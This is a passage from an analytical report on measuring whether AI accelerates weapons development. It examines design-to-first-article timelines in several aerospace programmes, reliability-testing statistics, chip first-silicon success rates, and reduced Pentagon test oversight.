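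METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. But the terms described in the report allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the findings depended on it. GAO, which already audits the Pentagon's largest programmes, could use similar terms to check a missile maker's claim that AI saved time. It could publish the size of the saving and how it estimated the time the work would have taken without AI, while keeping the missile's design secret.

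## Time from design to first article

*Design-to-first-article time* is the elapsed time from the start of design to an accepted first article. It covers the engineering work where AI should help most, plus the tooling, manufacturing and inspection that designers have to wait for. In 2026 several laboratories and companies said AI had helped them build or fly new hardware in weeks or months. Each chose its own start and end points, so their figures measure different things.

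### Where to start and stop the clock

The time to first article could be measured from when a customer settles the requirement, when it signs a contract, or when engineers begin a design from nothing, which the industry calls a clean sheet. These events don't always come in that order, since a firm may start designing years before it has a customer.

The measurement could end when technicians finish a prototype, when the prototype first flies, or when a first article passes inspection. Most aerospace firms carry out this inspection under the AS9102 standard. Inspectors compare a part from the first production run with every dimension and note on the drawing. They also check the material certificates, special processes such as heat treatment, and any functional tests. The inspection isn't complete until the manufacturer has resolved every mismatch. Prototypes don't count as first articles.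 If the manufacturer later changes the design, the process or the factory, it has to repeat at least part of the inspection.

A missile has thousands of parts, and many need their own inspections before the inspection of the finished missile can be completed. Passing them all shows that the factory can build the missile as drawn. The design itself may still be poor, so buyers add their own acceptance tests.

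The choice of start and finish greatly affects the time measured for the T-7A Red Hawk, a jet that Boeing builds to train US Air Force pilots. Boeing's *Computer screen to first flight in three years* (2020) gives 36 months from computer screen to first flight. Boeing's *T-7A Red Hawk begins US production* (2021) also gives 36 months, but counts from a "firm concept" and specifies that the aircraft was the one Boeing entered in the Air Force's competition. That prototype first flew in December 2016, almost two years before Boeing won the contract.

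| Clock stops at | Time from firm concept (about December 2013) | Time from contract (September 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| First flight of the competition prototype, December 2016 | 3 years | Flew 21 months before the contract |
| First flight of the Air Force version, June 2023 | 9.5 years | 4.8 years |
| First delivery to a training base, December 2025 | 12 years | 7.2 years |
| Planned initial operational capability, 2027 | 13 to 14 years | 8 to 9 years |

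The last two dates come from The Aviationist (2026). None of the four dates marks an accepted first article. GAO found that the programme didn't plan to finish qualifying the pilots' escape system until after the production decision in spring 2026, so on a strict reading the T-7A still had no accepted first article when production began.

### Aires Tide

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, used AI and 3D printing to make a flight test vehicle called Aires Tide. It is a cone 11 feet tall that carries sensors to measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on its way to a target. NNSA (2026) described the process as 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than "traditional manufacturing", but did not name an earlier vehicle for comparison or list the steps it had timed.

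Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* gives a clearer baseline of about two years, the time it would normally take to design, build and test several vehicles from scratch. Researchers at Sandia and its partner laboratories did this between October 2025 and March 2026. Five months instead of 24 is 4.8 times as fast. For NNSA's figure of seven times to be right, the normal time would have to be 35 months. NNSA may have timed only the manufacturing, in which case we can learn little about design from its figure.

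Daniel Turner, who led the work at Sandia, says in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the laboratories have records from similar projects and can compare cost and time. Publishing those records would show where the figure of seven comes from.

The five months also ended before the vehicle's main flight tests. In May, researchers dropped two smaller versions from a balloon at 32,000 feet over Utah and recovered one. Sandia dates the drop of a half-size vehicle to 19 May, about seven and a half months after the project started. Measured to that date, the project was 3.2 times as fast as usual, if the usual two years included a comparable flight. A fall from that height is much slower and cooler than a warhead's return through the atmosphere. The full-size metal version went on display in Washington.

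AI did engineering work on the project, including helping to decide where to put the sensors and power connections. Turner describes an engineer who wants a structure that holds the payload in a certain place without letting it overheat. The AI runs the simulations, compares the results and offers several options, so the engineer no longer spends most of the day setting up each run by hand.

But the 3D printer may have saved at least as much time as the AI. It made the shell as seven nested pieces, all at once, in less than six days. Turner says that with standard manufacturing "it would take us forever". If tooling and machining such a shell normally adds nine months to the critical path, the printer would account for nearly nine of the 19 months saved, whether or not AI designed the shell. Neither NNSA nor Sandia says how much time each saved, and the two contributions may be hard to separate,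 because some AI-designed shapes might be impossible to machine.

The project also had resources that few engineers have. Three nuclear weapons laboratories and a production plant worked on it, using time on two of NNSA's biggest supercomputers. Outside firms couldn't print the shell at the size and speed the team needed, so the laboratories used their own printing centre. The difficulty Turner named was organisational, getting partners in different places to share design files. Another team with the same AI but an ordinary budget might take much longer.

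Sandia created Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator, not for production, so it will never have a first article. Its five-month timeline is best treated as evidence of how fast a well-funded laboratory can now make and test a prototype.

### A jet engine built by undergraduates

Students at MIT attempted something similar with far less experience; many had never seen the inside of a gas turbine. The JARVIS Challenge (Jet-engine AI Research and Validation Intensive Sprint) gave undergraduates four weeks and almost unlimited use of leading AI models. MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* describes the target as a small engine that would produce 50 to 100 pounds of thrust, burn ordinary jet fuel and complete five runs of 60 seconds each. The students could use MIT's machine shops, outside manufacturers and commercial design software.

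Thirty-one students formed seven teams. One team withdrew by the end of the first week, and three reached the final. Only one finalist, Fast and Fractured, got its small test combustor, the chamber where fuel burns, to light on the first attempt. Its members had never worked on gas turbines before and had relied heavily on AI to compare possible designs.

Two finalists had tested complete engines by the end of May. Fast and Fractured stopped its test when the rotor rubbed against the housing and seized. The winner, 811 Crew, started its engine, switched it to jet fuel and produced net thrust. MIT AeroAstro doesn't give a thrust figure for that engine or mention any team that completed the five runs.

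The four weeks probably don't cover the complete engines. MIT AeroAstro says the teams had that long to design, make, assemble and test an engine. But according to a photo caption in *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026), MIT News' version of the same article, they had four weeks to design an engine and to build and test only a scaled-down combustor. That is still quick for beginners, but a combustor has no spinning parts, and a spinning part ended Fast and Fractured's test.

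The challenge doesn't show whether AI made the students faster, because no group had to work without it. The winning team resisted using AI, but its members also knew more about engines. Zachary Cordero, one of the professors in charge, found that results closely tracked students' year of study, while the younger students used AI more. Simply comparing light and heavy users would therefore mostly mean comparing seniors with first-years.

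The staff's impressions are mixed. Andreea Bobu, another professor, thought that the fastest team in the sprint was experienced and relied heavily on AI, and that scepticism about AI had slowed the eventual winners. Several teams complained that the models' answers contained made-up facts, agreed with them too readily and showed little understanding of physical objects. The teams used models from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

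Zolti Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, concluded that AI can speed up this kind of engineering substantially but manufacturing remained "the fundamental rate-limiting step". Suppliers caused much of the trouble. AI searches found firms that had no interest in a student project with a tight deadline, and the parts that arrived came from firms where team members knew someone. A defence company with its own machine shop and large orders would wait less. The finding therefore supports the view that physical throughput limits the pace, but part of the delay came from the students' weak bargaining power.

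Manufacturing is easier to automate for some products, such as circuit boards. *JARVIS* (2026) describes an AI agent that designs, builds and tests circuit boards on a bench of machines. The agent first simulates each build on the bench, including the robot arm's movement, the heating of the board and the expected measurements. It then builds the real board and tests it by measuring it. These boards are prototypes, because a firm would normally produce them in quantity on another line. But a missile contains many boards, and they may be among the first of its parts for which AI shortens both the design and the first build.

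### Six weeks instead of 54

Shield AI is a California company whose Hivemind software flies aircraft without a pilot. In *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*, Terrill (2026) reports that Hivemind helped Honeywell Aerospace achieve autonomous flight in six weeks, compared with an estimated 54.

Honeywell's engineers began training on Hivemind in late April 2026 and first flew a drone with their new software in mid-June. In a demonstration on 8 July, the drone took off, followed a route, avoided a no-fly zone and landed. The team then spent three months on a harder task with two aircraft. In October, one aircraft found and tracked a target using Honeywell's own AI model, and the other flew to the target and delivered a payload. This second demonstration came more than five months after training began.

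Honeywell saved time mostly by using software it didn't have to write. Hivemind already handled route planning, mission management and communication between aircraft. Honeywell added its own functions and put the result on a multirotor drone. The work involved no new airframe, production tooling or first-article inspection. The six weeks don't include the years Shield AI spent developing Hivemind.

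Honeywell never did the project the slow way, so the 54 weeks are an estimate, and Terrill doesn't report how the companies reached it. Todd Giles, Honeywell Aerospace's chief technology officer, credited open architectures, which are shared standards that let software from different firms work together. These standards can save time even if AI writes none of the code.

An earlier case shows more precisely which work takes up the time. Engineers usually test flight software first on a simulated aircraft, then on the real flight computer, then in the aircraft itself. Shield AI (2026) reports that engineers at Mitsubishi Heavy Industries used Hivemind to go from the first step to the second in under two weeks, instead of the months it had previously taken, and reached the third in another two weeks. Mitsubishi had been maintaining its own test environment, built from several open-source products.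 Replacing it saved integration work that every new autonomous aircraft would otherwise need.

Faster integration could bring a drone into service sooner, but only if the airframe is finished before its software.

### Fast prototypes without modern AI

Engineers could build prototypes quickly long before AI. In June 1943 the US Army asked Lockheed for a jet fighter. Kelly Johnson's small team delivered the XP-80 prototype 143 days after starting work. It first flew in January 1944, 53 days after delivery, after the team replaced an engine damaged on the ground. The country was at war, few people had to approve anything, and the team could use an existing British jet engine.

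Lockheed redesigned the XP-80 around a larger American engine before putting it into production. The Army accepted the first production fighters in February 1945, about 20 months after the project started. That is still very fast, but more than four times as long as the famous 143 days for the XP-80 prototype.

Fast prototypes are weak evidence that AI is speeding up development. Firms rarely announce prototypes that took the usual time, and even if AI made no difference, some team would probably build a prototype in a few months this year and its employer would announce it.

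3D printing makes such results even more likely. Defense and Munitions published a company account of a cruise missile by CoAspire. CoAspire's plan was for the manufacturer Divergent to deliver the first fuselages, wings and fins within 10 weeks, and for complete missiles to start ground tests within 14 weeks. A successful flight test followed. The account credits Divergent's digital design tools and its printing. CoAspire brought its own missile design to the project, so some of the design work may have come before the 10 weeks.

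The T-7A's problems came after its prototype, which was built quickly. Boeing designed the aircraft digitally, using detailed 3D models that factories could work from directly. In Boeing's *T-7 advanced pilot training system* (2021), a company vice president said that, compared with traditional programmes, the T-7A had needed 80 percent fewer assembly hours and half the time to develop and check software, and that first-time engineering quality had improved by 75 percent. People now make very similar promises about AI.

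The Air Force originally planned to buy its first operational T-7As in 2023. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *T-7 Red Hawk Moves into Production with $219M Contract to Boeing*, problems with the ejection seat and flight control software delayed the purchase to 2024 and then 2025. Boeing reported faulty parts and supply problems in February 2024, and the Air Force announced another delay in January 2025. The Air Force approved low-rate production in spring 2026. According to Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force greenlights T-7A Red Hawk for production following Milestone C*, the programme office must still seek separate approval for each of the first three batches.

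Testing is later still. GAO reports that the programme expects to finish most developmental testing by April 2028 and the rest by May 2029. It attributes the delay mainly to the need for more engineering analysis, software that took longer than expected, and test aircraft that sat idle for lack of spare parts and maintenance staff. Today's AI might have helped with the analysis and the software. It could have forecast which spare parts would run short, but manufacturers would still have had to make them.

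Boeing's 2021 percentages could all be accurate despite the delays, because saving time on single tasks may not shorten the whole programme. Writing software in half the time helps less if flight tests keep uncovering faults. Boeing estimated that the T-7A would need four more interim software releases and then a further full release before the Air Force had a usable initial aircraft.

Supporters of digital engineering could reply that the T-7A was only partly digital. The programme has no plans for a self-updating digital twin, which GAO thinks could have reduced the risk of starting production before testing was complete. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to AI projects, whose teams may adopt the tools for drawing and simulation and leave the later stages much as they were.

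### The YFQ-44A's 556 days

Anduril's YFQ-44A, a jet-powered combat drone meant to fly alongside fighters with human pilots, first flew on 31 October 2025. Anduril said this was 556 days after development began (Cushman 2025, *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight*). Others have repeated the figure as the time from a clean sheet to first flight.

Counting back 556 days gives 23 April 2024. According to *Anduril FQ-44 Fury* (Parsch, 2025), the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics as the two remaining competitors that month. The 556-day count therefore seems to start when Anduril won a place in the programme, when the design was already several years old.

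Blue Force Technologies, a small firm, began the aircraft as a drone named Fury, meant to play the enemy in fighter pilots' training. The War Zone's *The Rise Of Fury* dates the initial work to 2019 and 2020, and says the general shape was settled well before 2022. In January 2023 the firm tested part of the propulsion system on the ground. Aviation Week's *Anduril Buys Advanced UAV Jet Designer Blue Force Technologies* says Fury had already completed its critical design review, at which engineers check that a design is detailed enough to build. Anduril bought the firm in September 2023.

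| Clock starts when | Time to first flight |
|---|---|
| Anduril says development began, April 2024 | 556 days, or 18 months |
| Anduril bought Blue Force Technologies, September 2023 | 785 days, or 26 months |
| The Air Force awarded contracts for Fury, March 2022 | About 43 months |
| Blue Force Technologies began initial work, 2019 | About six years |

The longest figure is partly unfair to Anduril, because it may include time when the project nearly stopped after the Air Force cancelled its plan for the training drone in 2023. Anduril also had to turn a training aid into a weapon, but the aircraft kept much the same form. Parsch estimates that the YFQ-44A is 20 feet long with a 17-foot wingspan, the same dimensions Blue Force Technologies gave for Fury. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says the design came out of Bandit, its earlier programme for a training drone. The 556 days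 are still fast for a jet of this kind, but they measure how long Anduril took to turn an existing design, not a "clean sheet" one, into a flying prototype.

Anduril didn't credit AI with the speed. A spokesperson told Cushman that it came from an intense focus on the schedule, a simple aircraft, and close work with the Air Force, which had access to the design files. AI's main role is to fly the drone, which may have delayed the first flight. In The War Zone's *Anduril’s YFQ-44 Fury ‘Fighter’ Drone Has Flown (Updated)*, an Anduril vice president says autonomy was the hard part, and the company chose to tackle it before the first flight rather than rush to fly. General Atomics flew its rival drone first, but it also had a head start. AFRL traces its aircraft to a drone that flew in February 2024.

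The YFQ-44A that flew in October 2025 wasn't a first article either. By then Anduril had made hundreds of small design changes to make it easier to manufacture, and the company planned to move production to a new factory. Flight testing was still going on a year later. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that several of the Air Force's new drones flew together in October 2026, weeks after an F-22 pilot directed one of Anduril's drones.

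### A version worth tracking

None of the figures from these projects covers the full time from the start of design to an accepted first article. A useful series of figures would need the same start and end points for every product.

Analysts should count from the first day that engineers worked on the design that became the product, even if they worked for another firm at the time. Long pauses should be reported separately. Analysts should also give the time from the contract date, which outsiders can check more easily. For the YFQ-44A, they would publish both the six years and the 18 months, and the year the project lost its first customer.

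The measurement should stop when the buyer accepts a complete unit from the intended production line. The unit must have passed its AS9102 inspection and the same acceptance tests as earlier products. If the buyer drops a test, the data should show a break at that point, because otherwise the rule change will look like faster engineering.

Comparisons should stay within one class of product, such as small cruise missiles with a similar range and share of new parts. A state that switched from ballistic missiles to propeller drones would cut its average time sharply without getting any faster at making either.

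Single cases vary too much to show a trend, so each class needs a median and a measure of spread. Suppose design began on seven small cruise missiles in the same year. Five reached an accepted first article after 20, 24, 26, 31 and 40 months, and two are still unfinished after 48. The median of all seven is 31 months, but leaving out the two unfinished missiles would lower it to 26.

The median can fall even if the slowest programmes don't speed up, so it helps to look at the spread as well. If five of the next seven missiles take 12, 14, 15, 18 and 40 months, and the other two are again unfinished after 48, the median drops from 31 months to 18, but the three slowest programmes are no faster than before. In that case, AI may have sped up the straightforward designs while doing little for those with stubborn faults or missing suppliers. A state that needs one particular missile can't count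 on getting it in the median time.

Few countries start seven similar missiles in a year, so tracking parts would give results much sooner than tracking whole missiles. A large manufacturer inspects many new parts every year and already has to keep the records. An auditor could measure the time from the start of each part's design to the close of its AS9102 first article inspection, then compare brackets with brackets and circuit boards with circuit boards. Finishing a bracket sooner may not mean finishing the missile sooner, but if even brackets take as long as they used to, there is little reason to expect missiles to take less time.

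If the median time for complete missiles fell by half within two years, with the standard unchanged, that would favour the view that intelligence is the binding constraint, since the physical view predicts a fall of about a quarter. It wouldn't show that AI was responsible, because 3D printing or extra money could have the same effect. It also wouldn't show that the factory could make a thousand missiles, or that they would work reliably in service.

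Analysts should also record the date of the first working prototype. The XP-80 prototype came about 15 months before the first production fighters. If prototypes keep arriving sooner but first articles don't, the time saved in design is being lost waiting for tooling, suppliers or tests, as people who stress physical throughput would expect. If AI speeds up those later steps too, the gap between prototype and first article should shrink.

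## Test failures and the number of tests needed

Failed tests can take up much of the time between a working prototype and an accepted first article. The failure rate alone may not show whether AI is helping, however. Better designs should fail less often, but a team that has found a faster way to work may fail more often as a result.

Suppose two teams are developing the same small rocket motor. The first starts firing rough versions in the second month, fails in 8 of 20 firings and has a qualified motor after 14 months. The second spends a year on analysis before firing anything. It fails in only 1 of 5 firings, but that failure reveals a flaw in casings it has already ordered, and its motor takes 24 months to qualify. The first team finishes ten months sooner despite having twice the failure rate. If AI makes redesign quick and cheap, more teams may work like the first one, and failures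 could become more common as development speeds up.

A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites GAO's finding that the Pentagon policies covering most weapons spending largely leave out practices such as involving testers early.

Four other measures tell an analyst more than the raw failure rate:

| Measure | Definition | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass success | Share of designs whose first complete version passes every required test without a design change | Firms choose easier designs |
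| Physical tests per qualified design | All physical tests, including those of abandoned designs, divided by the number of designs that qualify | Buyers waive tests |
| Time from failure to retest | Elapsed time from a failed test to the next valid test of the same function | Hardware or a test slot happens to be free |
| Share of failures predicted | Failures that a simulation forecast before the test, divided by all failures | The simulation forecasts failure too often |

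First-pass success matters because a design that fails must be revised and tested again. If each version has a 25 percent chance of passing, a design needs four attempts on average. At 50 percent, it needs two. With six months between each failure and the retest, the higher pass rate saves a year on average.

The time from failure to retest is most useful when analysts split it into finding the cause, changing the design, building another unit and waiting for a test slot. AI should shorten the first two soonest. To measure the share of failures that simulations predict, engineers have to file their forecasts before the test, since it is much easier to make a simulation reproduce a failure afterwards. Analysts also need to count false alarms, because a simulation that forecast failure in every test would score 100% on this measure.

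All these measures depend on what counts as a failure. FlightGlobal reports that only one of three fiscal 2025 tests of AARGM-ER, a US missile for attacking air-defence radars, succeeded. In one of the other two, range safety staff terminated the weapon after its release. An analyst who excluded that flight as an interrupted test would get a failure rate of one in two instead of two in three, so testers should define failure in advance.

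### Why reliability takes so many flights

A missile can pass every test and still be unreliable if there were only a few tests. If its reliability is R, meaning that each flight succeeds with probability R, then the chance that n independent flights all succeed is R^n. A buyer who wants to show reliability R at confidence C asks for a run of successes so long that a missile no better than R would have at most a 1 − C chance of achieving it:

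R^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest number of flights:

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), rounded up

This is the *zero-failure rule*. At 90 percent confidence it gives the following numbers:

| Reliability to show | Successes needed in a row | Chance of passing if true reliability is 95% | Chance of passing if it is 99% |
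|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 32% | 80% |
| 95% | 45 | 10% | 64% |
| 99% | 230 | Almost none | 10% |

To show 90 percent reliability, the buyer needs 22 flights if none fail, but 38 if one fails.

The formula doesn't depend on how engineers designed the missile, so design work alone can't reduce the number of tests required. AI can still help a missile pass by improving its design. If its true reliability rises from 95 to 99 percent, its chance of 22 successes in a row rises from 32 to 80 percent.

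At the pace of PrSM's first six flights, 22 flights would take about eight years. But once the design is settled, the flights don't have to be spread out, and an army with 22 missiles and an available test range could fire them all within weeks. The rule therefore sets a minimum number of missiles but no minimum time. The time depends on how fast the factory can build the missiles and the range can test them.

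Even if all 11 of PrSM's flight tests before production had succeeded, they would have shown with 90 percent confidence only that the missile was at least 81 percent reliable. If the Army wanted more assurance than that, it must have relied on other evidence too.

### Evidence that can stand in for flights

Ground tests of components can sometimes replace flight tests. Suppose a missile works if its motor, seeker and warhead all work, and these parts fail independently. The missile's reliability, R, is then the product of theirs. If each part is ground-tested 22 times, the chance that all 66 tests succeed is R^22, the same as the chance that 22 flights of the whole missile succeed. If all the ground tests succeed, they would therefore show 90 percent reliability without any flights.

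In practice the parts also affect each other, for instance when the motor shakes the seeker. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes a similar problem in chips that fail when hardware and software interact under real operating conditions, even though their separate blocks all pass their checks. Finding faults of this kind requires some flights of the complete missile.

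Earlier tests can also count. In the simplest Bayesian version of the rule, evidence worth m successful flights reduces the number still needed from n to n − m. If an older version of the missile flew 20 times without failure, and the buyer decides that each of those flights is worth half a new one, then m is 10 and 12 new flights are enough to show 90 percent reliability. The choice of half is then open to dispute. Such disputes will arise more often if the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, makes more use of data from contractors' tests and early development, as it says it wants to in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

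Counting only passes and failures also discards information. Suppose a motor casing bursts at 100 bar, and the peak pressure in five firings averages 70 bar with a standard deviation of 5. The bursting point is then six standard deviations above the average. If peak pressures follow a normal distribution, five firings are enough to show with 90 percent confidence that the casing is more than 99 percent reliable against bursting. Showing 99 percent reliability by counting passes would take 230 firings. But five firings are too few to check whether extreme pressures follow a normal distribution, and the result covers only one way the motor can fail.

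Simulation is the most disputed substitute, and the one that AI could supply in the largest quantities. A thousand simulated successes don't count as a thousand flights, because the rule assumes independent tests and all the simulations use the same equations. If there is a 10 percent chance that the equations leave out an important fault, that chance is still 10 percent after a million runs. Wang points out that if several AI models check the work, they may share training data or work from the same mistaken requirement, so their agreement adds less confidence than it seems to.

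One argument for simulation is that physical tests have gaps too. DOT&E accepts that live testing in every combat scenario isn't feasible, so for some conditions a simulation may be the best evidence available. It supports using simulations as long as engineers keep comparing the simulated predictions with physical results. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one master plan because the plans lacked the resources to validate simulations.

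Much of the disagreement stems from how much a new weapon differs from anything engineers have already tested. If they add a new fin to a missile that has flown hundreds of times, they can check the simulation against plenty of data, and a few flights may be enough. They have much less data for checking a simulation of a new hypersonic glider. The zero-failure rule also applies to the simulator. Before engineers can say with 90 percent confidence that it predicts at least 90 percent of failures, it has to predict 22 real failures without missing any. Reliable missiles fail so rarely that collecting 22 failures from flights would take a long time, though engineers can also break components on purpose.

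Few weapons programmes are ready to replace many test flights with simulation. In its 2026 assessment, GAO found that few programmes test a fully digital prototype of the whole weapon in a simulated operational environment.

Cheaper physical tests can also replace some flights. The US Navy is developing a hypersonic missile, Conventional Prompt Strike, that destroys its target with fragments. DOT&E's *Conventional Prompt Strike (CPS)* describes a June 2025 trial of whether the Navy could fire the warhead from a large gun. This would cost less than using a rocket sled or a complete missile, and the Navy planned to fire warheads at real targets this way in fiscal 2026. AI might help engineers devise such tests, but someone would still have to build the warheads and targets.

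### Whether failures are becoming rarer

During development, engineers fix the faults they find, so reliability changes from one test to the next. A common *reliability-growth model* describes this with

N(t) = λt^β

where N(t) is the expected number of failures after an amount of testing t, such as hours or flights. λ sets the overall number of failures, and β describes how quickly they accumulate. The failure rate at any point is the slope of this curve, λβt^(β−1). When β is 1, the rate stays constant. Below 1, failures are becoming rarer, and above 1, they are becoming more frequent.

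A small difference in β can greatly change the number of tests needed. With λ at 1 and β at 0.7, a missile has about seven failures in its first 16 flights and still fails about three times in ten after that. With β at 0.5, it has four failures in its first 16 flights and then fails one time in eight. The first missile would need about 310 flights in total to reach that failure rate.

If missiles developed with AI had a β of 0.5 and similar earlier missiles had 0.7, the engineers might be learning more from each test. But a team that starts with a rough prototype also tends to have a low β, because it quickly removes many obvious faults. AI that removed those faults before the first flight could raise β, since only the ones that are hard to fix would be left. Analysts therefore need to look at λ as well, and to know whether the tests became easier over time.

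When t counts flights, β measures learning per flight, not per month. If AI halves the time from failure to retest but engineers learn as much from each flight as before, the programme will finish sooner but β will not change.

Missile programmes have too few failures to estimate β well. With four failures and an estimate of 0.5, the 90 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.97. Reliably distinguishing a β of 0.5 from one of 0.7 would take about 140 failures in each group. A maker of cheap drones or a test centre for batteries or circuit boards might collect that many, but a hypersonic missile programme won't.

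### Why fewer chips work the first time

Chip design has the best public data series on first-pass success. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, and Wilson Research Group survey engineers every two years about *first-silicon success*, meaning that the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough for production. If it isn't, the firm has to change the design and make another version, called a respin.

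| Survey | First-silicon success |
|---|---|
| 2010 to 2020 | 30 to 33%, apart from 26% in 2018 |
| 2022 | 24% |
| 2024 | 14% |
| 2026 | 5% |

The figures up to 2020 come from Siemens EDA's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. The next two come from Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, which also reports that 75 percent of projects in the 2024 survey were behind schedule, up from about two thirds. The latest figure comes from Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, published in September 2026.

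Part of the fall may be due to a change in who answered. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that the survey recruited from industry lists until 2022 and has used a commercial sample provider since 2024. The drop from 24 to 14 percent spans that change, so its size is unreliable. The later drop, from 14.4 to 5 percent, came after the change and isn't affected by it. The 2026 survey had 320 participants working on custom chips, and if all of them answered this question, 5 percent means about 16 people. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure would be roughly 3 to 8 percent, still well below 14.

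Over the same period, AI became common in checking chip designs. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of participants report using AI beyond pilot projects, although the survey's definition of AI includes older machine-learning methods and only 9 percent say it is broadly integrated into their work. Participants most often report higher productivity and faster debugging, but the industry's rate of first-silicon success has not risen. This does not show that AI makes chips fail, because other things changed as well.

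Rising complexity is the main alternative explanation for the fall in first-silicon success. Nearly all the chips in the survey now contain a processor, and many are AI accelerators, whose behaviour is hard to specify and check. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the fall is especially large among firms such as carmakers that used to buy chips and now design their own. But Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* argues that there aren't enough leading-edge designs to account for the fall.

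A simple calculation supports that doubt. If easy chips succeed 40 percent of the time and hard ones 4 percent, the share of easy chips would have to fall from 29 percent to 3 percent to produce the drop in the overall success rate between 2024 and 2026. Such a big change in two years is unlikely, and it is more plausible that the hard chips also became harder or that firms became more willing to risk failure.

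Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, according to an executive quoted in Semiconductor Engineering. Another executive describes companies that used to make one chip every 18 months and now want four or five a year, without a matching increase in staff. Such a company may choose to find faults by testing manufactured chips because it can't spare engineers for more simulation. Harry Foster, chief verification scientist at Siemens EDA, says the survey doesn't establish any single cause.

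To separate AI's effect from that of complexity, analysts would have to compare chips with similar functions, sizes and manufacturing processes, some designed with AI and some without. They would also need to know how many respins each firm had planned and when each chip entered production. If chips designed with AI needed more respins but reached production sooner, AI could be saving time even as the rate of first-silicon success fell.

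### Hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic missiles cost so much that each programme flies only a few before deciding what to do next. The Navy planned four flights for the prototype phase of Conventional Prompt Strike, which uses the same missile as the Army's Dark Eagle. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* reports that the Air Force has cut the planned test flights for its Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile (HACM) from seven to five, and quotes GAO's warning that the prototype schedule has "effectively zero margin left".

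The zero-failure rule shows how little such a small number of flights could establish about reliability, even with a perfect record:

| Flights | Reliability shown at 90% confidence if all succeed |
|---|---|
| 4 (prototype phase of Conventional Prompt Strike) | 56% |
| 5 (HACM's current plan) | 63% |
| 7 (HACM's original plan) | 72% |

Cutting two HACM test flights might save several months. It would also reduce the number of physical tests per design, which could easily be mistaken for progress even if nobody had found another way to get the evidence those flights would have provided.

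According to DefenseScoop, problems in flight testing forced the Army to call off several tests of its Dark Eagle hypersonic missile and pushed delivery to early 2026, more than two years late. The missile completed its first successful end-to-end flight in December 2024. DOT&E's *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* says there won't be enough data for a full evaluation until operational tests finish in early 2027. Sandboxx's *Military still faces delays in its hypersonic weapon programs* reports that the Army and Navy flew another test in March 2026. None of these sources gives the time from each failure to the next valid test, which would help show whether analysis or hardware was delaying the programme.

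A successful flight also doesn't prove that the weapon will destroy its target. The first sled and flight tests of Conventional Prompt Strike had no realistic targets, and DOT&E still lacks the data for even a preliminary assessment of the missile's lethality.

Results for US weapons as a whole were poor in fiscal 2025. DOT&E judged 4 of the 11 systems it could assess (36 percent) to be operationally effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. It judged 3 of 13 (23 percent) to be suitable for use in the field, which includes being reliable and easy to maintain, compared with 48 percent before. With so few systems, luck could explain the first result fairly easily. If the long-run rate hadn't changed, a group of 11 systems would do this badly about one time in five. The chance of a result as bad as the second would be about 6 percent.

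### How failures could disappear from view

Following these measures requires someone to observe the tests and publish the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number had risen to 45 by September. Over the fiscal year, the list of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173. Some of the programmes removed no longer needed separate oversight because they had finished testing, been cancelled or been merged with others.

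If the same share of programmes had serious failures in both years, and DOT&E reported all the failures on its list, reported failures would fall by 35 percent only because the list was shorter. An observer who looked only at the total might credit AI with making weapons more reliable.

The five-year pathway has even less coverage. Military Times says DOT&E oversaw just 15 of its about 110 efforts in February 2026. Staff told GAO they worried that the armed services could use the pathway to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. If that happened, weapons would appear to need fewer tests and less time.

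Oversight can also become less thorough for programmes that stay on the oversight list. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes, but staff had more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they didn't know well, and lost access to test data for about two months. Staff told GAO this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO didn't confirm any such case. The quality of testing didn't clearly get worse in fiscal 2025. DOT&E rated 16 of 26 test efforts adequate, about the same share as in earlier years, though most of that fiscal year came before the cuts.

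On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, so the public no longer has easy access to the results. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says an official attributed the decision to fears that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US military weaknesses. The worry is reasonable, since AI can combine scattered details much faster than people can. Better AI could therefore give governments a reason to hide the data that would show whether AI was improving their weapons.

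The watchdog group POGO argues that the removal appears to break federal law, which requires an unclassified annual report and public posting. In August it found many of the files still online at their old addresses and made copies available. Those copies provide a baseline for earlier years, but analysts will need new reports to extend it. Analysts should follow the same programmes from year to year and mark a programme as missing if the reports stop covering it. If they counted it as having no failures instead, the measured failure rate would fall whenever oversight was reduced.

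## How long factories take to reach full output

After an army qualifies a missile, it still needs a factory that can make thousands of copies. *Factory ramp duration* is the time from the decision to build or expand a plant until the plant sustains output at its planned rate and quality.

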